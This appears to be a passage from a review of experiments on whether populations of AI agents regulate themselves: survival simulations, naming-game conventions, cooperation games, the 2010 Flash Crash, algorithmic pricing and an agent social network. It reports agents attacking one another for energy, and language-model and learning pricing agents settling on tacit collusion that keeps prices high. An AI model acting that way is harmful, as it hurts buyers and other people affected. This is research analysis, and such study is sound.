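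Masumori and Ikegami gave language model agents no goal in the prompt, yet the agents gathered food, shared it and reproduced. The prompt did list reproduction among the available actions and showed each agent its descendants. With plentiful food, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps. The researchers used only this model in that experiment because unlimited growth made it too expensive to test others, and they capped the population at 60 in later runs. Because the cap limited growth, those runs could not establish whether hunger or restraint would have done so.

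In another experiment, two agents started with 20 units of energy each in a world with no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3%, and GPT-4.1 did neither. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so the exact rates mean little. Still, the effect of one added sentence is hard to reconcile with a fixed instinct.

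*TerraLingua* (2026) measures how long populations last. Twenty agents start on a 50 × 50 grid, all running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each agent lives at most 100 steps, so a population survives only by reproducing. Agents can also leave written notes for others. Each condition has five runs, which stop at extinction or after 3,000 steps.

| Condition | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
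| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 |
| Plentiful food, memory of 20 steps | 419 |
| Scarce food, memory of 20 steps | 755 |
| Scarce food, no motivating prompt | 1,590 |
| Standard: scarce food, memory of 1 step, minimal prompt | 1,671 |
| Standard, but agents can't read notes | 2,251 |

The creative populations wrote a lot, hardly reproduced, and died out around the time their founders would have died anyway. Food was generally not the limiting factor, since with equal memory, populations with plentiful food lasted little more than half as long as those with scarce food. *TerraLingua* suggests that longer memories overloaded the agents, which would also explain why populations that couldn't read notes lasted longest. Each condition had five runs, so the order of the middle rows could easily change.

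No one disturbed these populations to see whether their numbers recovered, so the table isn't evidence of regulation.

### A population that jumps

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether AI populations respond gradually to changes in incentives, and published the predictions and pass criteria before running the experiment. Someone who hopes to steer such a population might rely on a gradual response, planning to raise an incentive a little, watch the effect, and adjust.

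Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, over 18 rounds. A reward rose towards position 12, where it reached $12g$. Position 0 paid no such reward but offered a steering bonus, $\gamma$. Agents also earned a little for standing with their neighbours. The theory under test predicted that the population's average distance from 0 would be proportional to

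$$\frac{V g}{\gamma},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the agents' positions. If the agents stayed equally spread out, doubling the bonus would halve the distance. Qian ran nine combinations eight times each. The table gives the average distance from 0.

| Highest competing reward, $12g$ | Bonus 2 | Bonus 6 | Bonus 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 24.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 10.6 |

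When the bonus exceeded the best competing reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in every run. Otherwise they nearly always gathered near 12. With a bonus of 6 against a reward of 8.4, seven runs ended between 10 and 14.6 and one ended at 0.3, so even the values just above 10 don't represent a halfway response. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs and so never showed the spread that the theory requires.

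Two earlier experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model also found no smooth response, but in those the model barely reacted to the payouts.

Part of the jump follows from the design. Every agent could read the payouts, so a lone agent should also switch once the bonus became the better offer. Twenty copies of one model have the same switching point and move together. If agents had different switching points, the share that moved would be

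$$F(\gamma) = \text{the fraction of agents whose switching point is below } \gamma,$$

and this could rise gradually. A mixed population might therefore respond to small adjustments where a uniform one doesn't. The odd runs near the boundary probably do reflect interaction, since the reward for company can hold a group in the poorer place once it has gathered there.

In a uniform population, the lack of a response to one small change is weak evidence about how agents will respond to the next. With a competing reward of 8.4, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no effect, while cutting $g$ by the same 0.5 brought every agent to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian remarks that the two changes are equal in size, but one raises the bonus by 8% and the other cuts the best competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4. A regulator who doesn't know the gap between the bonus and the agents' best alternative may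 see no effect for a long time and then a complete reversal. Near the boundary between these outcomes, a single trial can also mislead, because chance decides where the group ends up.

Qian started each run afresh. Moving a population that has already settled could be harder, particularly if its members gain from staying together.

### Restraint learned from reading

The table answers the four questions from the first section for each experiment. The last column is the least certain.

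| Experiment | Variable | Forcing | Opposing response | Probable source of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues; Curvo and colleagues | Fish stock | None, apart from greedy or careless members | Smaller catches after talk | Training, sometimes the prompt |
| Borah | Money pool | None from outside; one member gains power | Little, in most models | Training and the payment rule |
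| Rehm | Fish stock | Shrinking lake | Catch limits, sharing, exile | Laws the agents wrote from a fixed menu |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Energy reserve | Demand above renewal | Too weak to stop the fall | The reserve's own growth |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Number of agents | None | None seen below the cap | The experimenters' cap |
| *TerraLingua* | Number of agents | None during a run | Not tested | Unknown |
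| Qian | Average position | Different payouts in different runs | None; agents follow the better offer | Payouts in the prompt |

Agents that share sensibly may have learned to do so from human writing rather than from interacting with each other. Masumori and Ikegami trace their agents' behaviour to human writing, and *TerraLingua* attributes its agents' cooperativeness partly to training on human feedback.

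One way to check is to keep the arithmetic and change the story. Curvo and colleagues turned the lake into a shared house where five agents must clear away trash before it makes the house unlivable. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, three survived every run with fish and eight with trash. The trash agents also discussed taking turns, as housemates do, which the fishing agents never did. If the dynamics of the population alone decided the outcome, the story shouldn't have mattered this much. (Translating the fishing prompts into Japanese, by contrast, changed little.)

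As another check, Piatti and colleagues asked agents for a decision with no group present. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time, so the successful groups must have gained something from interacting. But the models that chose better alone also had the groups that lasted longest. Training and interaction both seem to matter, but these results don't measure how much each contributes.

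Qian gave every agent its own random labels for the 16 positions, so a shared preference for a particular label, learned in training, couldn't have drawn the agents together. This doesn't rule out a more general habit from training, such as picking the highest number in a table.

None of these studies cut off the feedback, which is the basic control described in the first section. In GovSim, an experimenter could shrink the lake halfway through a run, then show some groups the true stock and others the stock recorded from an undisturbed lake. Borah's experiment with a lying king comes closest to this control, but the king also takes fish money out of the pool without limit, so the effect of the false report is hard to isolate.

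Even agents that respond clearly to the true stock could be applying a lesson learned from their training text. A test would need rules that contradict what people usually write about shared resources, such as a stock that grows faster the more the agents take from it. Agents that worked this out together and took more would be adapting to the actual rules, while agents that kept conserving would be applying the learned lesson and getting a worse result.

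## Experiments on norms and opinions among language models

A norm, unlike a fish stock, consists of the agents' own behaviour. The shared variable might be the word they use for something, how generous they are, or how hostile they are. A population regulates this variable if it pulls deviating members back towards the usual behaviour, or at least stops the deviation from spreading. It could instead amplify the deviation as members copy it from one another.

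Lai and colleagues, who argue that AI populations can regulate themselves, tested this on the agents from their cocktail party.

### One selfish player at the party

The test of toxic behaviour is a game in which two agents get $100 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which grows by 30% and is then split equally. Each dollar contributed returns 65 cents to the giver and 65 cents to the partner. If both contribute everything, both end up with $130. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends up with $65 and the other with $165.

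The toxic agent always contributed nothing. Lai and colleagues traced its effect along a chain. A normal agent played with the toxic one and then with a second normal agent, which then played with a third. Some chains consisted of Claude 2.1 agents that had never talked to anyone. Two others were drawn from the ten agents at the party. The first two players had talked often in one of these chains and never in the other. Lai and colleagues ran the games 20 times and later repeated the study with Claude 3 Opus.

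| Agents | Fall in contribution after meeting the toxic agent | Fall after meeting an agent that had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, no earlier conversations | $38.50 | $53.00 |
| Claude 2.1, party members who had talked often | $20.25 | no effect |
| Claude 2.1, party members who had never talked | $13.25 | no effect |
| Claude 3 Opus, no earlier conversations | $26.00 | $27.35 |
| Claude 3 Opus, party members | $25.25 | $10.50 |

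Among agents with no earlier conversations, the damage was at least as large at the second step as at the first, while among party members it shrank or disappeared. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it is what would be expected from a population that could contain bad behaviour. The claim that conversation also protects the agent that meets the toxic player is weaker, because with Claude 3 Opus the two groups reacted almost identically.

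However, nobody corrected or excluded the toxic agent. The party members simply kept giving, which costs 35 cents on the dollar against a partner who gives nothing. All the Claude 2.1 party members also came from a single party, so repeating the games 20 times says little about how other parties would turn out. And the study lacks a control for the text itself. An experimenter could give agents a friendly transcript of other agents' conversations, equally long, and see whether they become just as generous. If they did, the cause would be warm words in the prompt and not a norm that the group had developed. (As with the fishers in the previous section, training could also explain much of the generosity.)

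Lai and colleagues found that the party's conversations were exclusively positive, even sycophantic. In the one party conversation that the paper prints, two agents thank each other for their wisdom in increasingly elaborate terms until they bow and leave. Over the 30 rounds, pairs that talked more than five times drifted away from what the rest of the group was discussing, and agents running on Gemini Pro sometimes mixed several languages in one sentence.

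Mutual praise looks like positive feedback, since each compliment prompts another and neither agent has a reason to stop. It may have kept contributions high in the money game, where one player explained its $100 contribution by praising its partner's thoughtful commitment in earlier talks. But the trust that comes with praise could also protect a harmful member. Lai and colleagues expect that a trusted insider who betrayed the group would do more damage than an outsider could. They did not test this, because their toxic player was a newcomer.

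### How a population settles on a word

Larger experiments have used simpler behaviour. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a word. Their version works like this:

1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
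3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees what the other chose and adds the result to a memory of its last five games.
5. The program picks another pair.

The agents aren't told that they belong to a population, and they are rewarded only for agreeing within their pair. Even so, populations of each of the four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) came to use a single letter. Groups of 200 did too.

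When Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each about half the time. This serves as a control without feedback, and it shows that the agreement came from the agents' reactions to past games.

At first, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99.4% of successes and switched to their partner's letter after 97.3% of failures. But when both agents in a failed pair switch, they swap letters, and the population is no closer to agreement.

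The symmetry between M and Q broke in the third game. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q in only 45%. M's share of choices rose to about 56% by the third game, so agents that chose M were more likely to succeed and therefore to choose it again. All 40 populations ended up using M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that agents lack individually. An agent with no memory does lack it, but each agent shows a preference for M in how it reacts to certain histories, so testing a single agent on every history would reveal that preference. The effect also varies between models. Claude's populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

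### Tipping by a committed minority

Once a population agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced some of its members with agents that always used the other letter. This committed minority acts as a forcing. When it was small, the remaining agents still succeeded in most of their games and mostly kept their convention, but they all switched when it was large enough. In the table, M is the letter that populations tended to choose on their own.

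| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any pressure, even when every memory of every agent contained only successful games with Q. Agreement on Q was therefore not an attractor for them, while agreement on M was a strong one. (For most models, the figures are the smallest groups that succeeded within 30 rounds. A smaller group might have succeeded with more time.)

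These populations regulate themselves in the weak sense, because they return to their convention when the minority promoting another is small enough. The size they can withstand depends heavily on what the minority is promoting. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of agents needed to change the convention in large populations choosing between names of emotions. With one DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the population from one word to another, but more than 63% were needed to move it back. For another pair of words, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. One convention collapsed by itself, and no minority of any size could restore it.

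A convention that resists one challenger may therefore give way to another, and a population that can't be moved directly to an alternative may reach it in stages. Moving in stages might also lead a population out of a harmful convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the critical mass also depends on which agents meet each other, and warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable. The experiments described here paired agents at random, but few real networks work that way.

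### What changes when the group grows

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a test on 20 agents often doesn't predict what 20,000 would do. Running thousands of language models is expensive, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games. They then simulated populations that followed these probabilities, after checking that such simulations closely matched results from actual models.

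They tested eleven pairs of words on four models and found three effects:

- **Amplification:** a slight individual preference became a strong collective one.
- **Creation:** agents with no initial preference produced populations that had one. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.
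- **Reversal:** individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Amplification occurs because chance variation averages out in a large group, leaving even a small preference to decide the majority. If each agent has a 51% chance of choosing a certain word first, that word wins the majority of first choices in about 58% of groups of 101, but in 98% of groups of 10,001. Creation and reversal also require agents to react differently to mirror-image histories, as in the Q and M experiment.

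Above a certain size, the outcome no longer depended on luck at all. The threshold ranged from 2 agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to roughly 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White"). To explain it, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an unlimited population. If $x_k$ is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j\,P_k(i,j),$$

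where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after playing one in state $j$. Agents leave each state as they play, and others arrive from games elsewhere. Complete agreement on either word is always a balance point in this equation, but it may or may not be stable. For most pairs, either only the favoured word was stable, or both were and the starting position led to the favoured one. For "less" and "more", neither was stable in Llama populations, so large groups never agreed.

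A developer who tests ten agents might therefore see a mild and variable preference, and then release thousands that all make the same choice. However, all the agents in each simulation followed the same model, so a mixed population could behave quite differently.

### Agreement without correction

According to the supplement to the 2024 experiment, any permitted letter in the naming game is a plausible answer, so "a notion of error is undefined". The populations reached agreement and defended it, which makes agreement an attractor. To correct an error, the agents must also get a signal that their shared behaviour is bad, and it must be strong enough to outweigh the penalty for deviating from the group.

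The game's own payoffs show how strong. Suppose that everyone uses convention A, which costs each user $h$ points per game because it is inefficient or harmful. An alternative, B, has no such cost, and a share $p$ of the population already uses it. On average, a game is then worth

$$100(1-p) - 50p - h \quad \text{to a user of A, and} \quad 100p - 50(1-p) \quad \text{to a user of B.}$$

Switching to B pays only if

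$$p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{h}{300}.$$

If A harms each agent by 60 points, everyone would gain 60 by switching together, but no agent gains by switching until 30% of the others have. An agent would benefit from switching alone only if the harm reached 150 points. If people outside the population bear the harm, then $h = 0$ for the agents, and they resist a better convention as firmly as a worse one.

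Language models don't follow these calculations exactly, as the thresholds from 0 to 67% show. But the reasoning explains how a population can be very stable around a harmful convention, since each agent avoids the penalty for disagreeing by sharing it. The convention may not hurt the agents that share it, whereas Daisyworld's temperature stays near what suits the daisies because a bad temperature hurts them.

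When a question has a correct answer, an experimenter could start a population in agreement on a wrong one, let the agents see evidence against it, and check whether they abandon it. The betting markets of Begin and colleagues come closer to this test than the naming game does, because their questions had correct answers. Interaction did not improve accuracy in those markets.

### Generosity and punishment across generations

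In games where generosity makes everyone richer, outcomes can be judged better or worse, and agents can respond to a particular offender. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 copies of a model play 12 rounds in which a donor gave away part of its money and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so generosity could benefit the donor only through reputation. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

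A donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what that earlier recipient had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The earlier steps matter because an agent that refuses to give to a selfish agent looks selfish itself, unless the next donor can see that the agent it refused was selfish. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one step, cooperation grew less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents.

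With the full chain, cooperation among Claude agents grew in three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where cooperation did not grow. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold stays ungenerous, which would mean there are two attractors, one generous and one ungenerous. Five runs are too few to establish this. GPT-4o agents grew less generous in all five of their runs, and in several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations generosity rose and then fell sharply.

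Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by paying to destroy their money. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents became somewhat richer on average, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a few cases across all the runs. Punishment this rare can hardly explain the gain by itself, but the threat of it might, or the difference could be due to chance.

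It isn't clear that selection made the Claude agents more generous. New agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they learned from, so generosity might have increased even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran this control in their experiment with arithmetic markets. When they removed agents at random and had a model rewrite the instructions of randomly chosen survivors, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. A change over generations may therefore reflect the tendencies of the model that rewrites the instructions.

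Newer models still tend to cooperate in pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Populations of 12 then evolved until only one attitude remained. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one won slightly more often for the other two.

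The more demanding test started with eight aggressive agents out of 12. If selection had no effect, aggression would win 67% of the time. It won in 12–65% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, so selection did work against it. But when 10% of moves were randomly reversed, aggression won in 52–77% of runs, and the correction largely disappeared. This is probably because a strategy that retaliates against betrayal can't easily distinguish an accidental betrayal from a deliberate one, so one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation.

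Selection led to much lower welfare in large groups than in small ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* let 512 simulated users copy more successful ones and tested groups of 4 and 64 in three games. The table shows the welfare the populations reached, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
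| Preventing a disaster that needs enough contributors | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The pot doubles and the group divides it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperators. If half the population cooperates, about 1 in 16 groups of 4 will contain only cooperators, while a group of 64 practically never will. These all-cooperator groups do well enough for others to copy them.

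An agent in a pair can also retaliate against the one that betrayed it by no longer cooperating, but agents in these larger groups cannot single out an offender. Players see only how many others cooperated, and an agent that withdraws its contribution hurts 62 bystanders along with the offender, who may then withdraw theirs. This could also explain why selection favoured cooperation in Zúñiga Bolívar's populations and selfishness here, though Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the cause is the size of the population or the way agents copy one another.

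Information about who did what may not be enough to restore the aim. *CoopEval* (2026) tested mixed groups of models in several such games. A reputation system raised welfare from 7% to 23% of the way to the best possible outcome, while letting the agents make contracts, under rules that the experimenters supplied, raised it to 80%.

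## Trading, pricing and social systems run by interacting software

Financial markets and online shops have run on interacting software for decades. Unlike the experiments with language models, they involve real money and disturbances that no researcher planned. Their recovery from a breakdown may come from the population of programs or from a rule that someone designed.

### The Flash Crash

Share prices usually change little from one second to the next, because some traders buy when others want to sell. Programs now do much of this trading. High-frequency traders, for example, buy and sell all day but hold few shares at any moment. This arrangement failed on 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, dropped another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

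Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. The crash started with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale.

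| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
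| About 2:51 | The program stops selling, with prices rising rapidly |

The program's rule created positive feedback. High-frequency traders were quickly reselling contracts to one another, which raised the trading volume, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. A rough model shows when this gets out of hand. Let $S_t$ be the program's sales in minute $t$, $m$ the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within the minute, and $B$ all other trading. Then

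$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + m\,S_t).$$

If each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times, each sale leads to $0.09m$ further sales by the program a minute later. When $m$ is more than about 11, the program's own selling is enough to make it sell faster and faster.

Meanwhile, the negative feedback that normally steadies the price could not grow strong enough to offset the selling, as in the minimal model of heavy and light users. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. High-frequency traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. During the 13 minutes before the halt, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought.

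Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the days before, so the crash could have happened without any of their programs malfunctioning. Behaviour that worked for ordinary imbalances failed when the imbalance was five times larger than the most the intermediaries were willing to hold.

The recovery began with a designed rule. The exchange's software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through, and an auction then set a new opening price. The buyers who came forward during the halt were part of the population, but the halt was imposed from outside it. The selling program ran for another five minutes while prices rose, so the recovery didn't depend on that selling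 ending. Nobody can say whether the price would have turned a few seconds later without the halt.

Individual shares had a second crisis at about the same time, and here designed pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so staff could check what was happening. This protects a single firm, but when many firms stopped at once, few buyers remained, and some orders went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. People at the firms checked their data and returned to the market, and by about 3 p.m. this had brought most shares back to normal. The exchanges and the US brokerage industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The regulators then introduced a shared five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes.

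### AI traders and herding

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Few firms use newer AI to trade, so claims about whether it makes such crashes more likely are mostly forecasts. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms use advanced AI in core trading. One reason is that firms find it too hard to interpret and predict. The committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, expected the risk to grow as firms deployed more advanced AI. It added that firms deciding whether to use AI agents may not consider the harm to everyone else, such as sharper price movements.

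Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes simulations that focus on herding, in which many agents sell together in a falling market. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. Neither document describes a market crash caused by AI agents.

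Experimental results are mixed. In a classic test of herding, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee repeated this test with language models in 2025. The models followed their own hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore their hints and copy the crowd, occurred in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans.

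This is good news about copying, but agents can make the same trade without copying, because they run on similar models and read the same news. It is unknown whether agents copy one another more when a market is under stress, which is when copying would matter.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which traders running on Claude or Gemini gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the more closely the price tracked the asset's underlying value. How closely depended on how strongly a model's trades responded to the gap between price and value. In a simplified version, each agent buys an amount

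$$\lambda\,(v + b - p),$$

where $p$ is the price, $v$ is the true value, $\lambda$ is the strength of the response, and $b$ is an error that all the agents share. With no shared error, this is negative feedback that holds the price at $v$. With one, the same feedback holds the price just as firmly at $v + b$.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced the asset together. More capable models in the experiment acted more alike. The improvement in the simulated market looks larger than it might elsewhere, since almost any trader who pays attention to value will do better than one who trades at random.

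Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's policy committee, that trading agents could collude, which is a separate risk from herding. Most of the evidence on collusion comes from software that sets prices for goods.

### Programs that punish a price cut

Competition normally keeps prices down because a seller who undercuts the others wins their customers. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate against a cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can develop tacit collusion by themselves.

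In their main simulation, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each round, both choose from 15 possible prices. Each program keeps a table $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run profit it expects from charging price $p$ in situation $s$, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 225 situations and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one of them:

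$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just made, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns, and $\delta = 0.95$ is the weight it gives to the next round. The programs start by trying random prices and do so less often over time. They can't communicate, their only aim is their own profit, and nobody tells them to match, threaten or punish a rival.

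We can calculate the profits at stake from the simulation's demand formula. In the table, 1,000 is the profit each seller makes at the competitive price, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone.

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 1,514 | 1,514 |
| A undercuts at 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 1,847 | 901 |

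A gains 333 in the round when it undercuts B. If B responds by cutting its price, and both charge the competitive price for even one round before raising prices again, A loses 514 in that round. So undercutting is profitable only for a seller that values the next round's profit at less than 65% of this round's, and the programs weighted it at 95%.

Calvano and colleagues found that the programs typically made 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. Two sellers charging the same price would make 85% of that extra profit at a price of about 1.77, a fifth above the competitive price.

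High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price. Both returned to roughly their old prices over the next several rounds, and the program that was forced to cut its price usually lost more than it gained. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits, most of the excess profit disappeared. This comes close to removing the feedback, because a rival's later price cut does little to deter a program that gives little weight to future profits.

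The simulation therefore provides answers to all four questions from the first section. The regulated variable is the price, the forcing is a price cut, and the opposing response is retaliation followed by a gradual return to the earlier price. The software learned this response. Programmers supplied the profit motive and the learning rule, but not the retaliation or the price it maintains. That price is an attractor and a set point that nobody chose, and it is bad for buyers.

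### How far it happens in real markets

The simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. One typical version took about 850,000 on average, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices once an hour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this slowness as one of two practical barriers for such programs. The other is that competitors may be able to exploit them. In *Artificial collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analysed how the learning rule works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals would behave differently from the simulated ones.

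The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020. In the 2020 version, stations with competitors raised their margins (the difference between the price and the wholesale cost) by about 9% on average after adopting the software, while stations without local competitors did not. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

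The software did not raise margins at stations without competitors, though it should have if it worked just by predicting demand better. The effect apparently depends on having another seller to react to, especially one that also uses software.

However, the study could not show how the software kept prices up. Assad and colleagues didn't see the programs' rules or know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. A program can also remove the reason for cutting prices without any learning, by matching every cut within minutes. In that case a programmer designed the response, but not necessarily the resulting price. German stations also have to report their price changes for publication almost immediately, which makes a cut easy to detect. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews earlier research,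 notes that collusion between learning programs depends on timing and on what each can observe.

The objection about training time is weaker for language models, because they start with general knowledge about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents much the same pricing task as Calvano and colleagues. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, though their instructions never mentioned collusion. Prices were lower when the prompt reminded agents that lower prices usually bring more sales than when it stressed long-run profit, but they were still above the competitive level. Small changes in wording therefore affected the outcome, as they did with the shared lake. The agents' written plans also expressed concern about price wars, which were probably described in the models' training text.

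Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. Real companies use different models, prompts and data and update them at different times, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. These differences could matter because, as the profit table shows, a single impatient seller, one whose owner wants results this quarter, may find undercutting worthwhile and break the arrangement. Tacit collusion by software is well established in simulations and probably happens in some petrol markets, but its extent elsewhere is unknown.

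Software that buys could make collusion harder or easier. Shopping agents can in principle compare every offer and choose the cheapest, but Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received in *Magentic Marketplace*, a test market of AI customers and businesses. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Competition among sellers would then reward speed, and nothing would restore quality if it fell. *Institutional AI* also summarises a study in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases and harmed consumers.

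### A social network of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that its homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts. At least roughly half of the registered agents had therefore never posted, so the active population was much smaller than the registered total.

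*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms. A community's style could thus be a regulated variable, with enforcement as the response. But agents also create positive feedback when they learn what earns approval and produce more of it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a measurement in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

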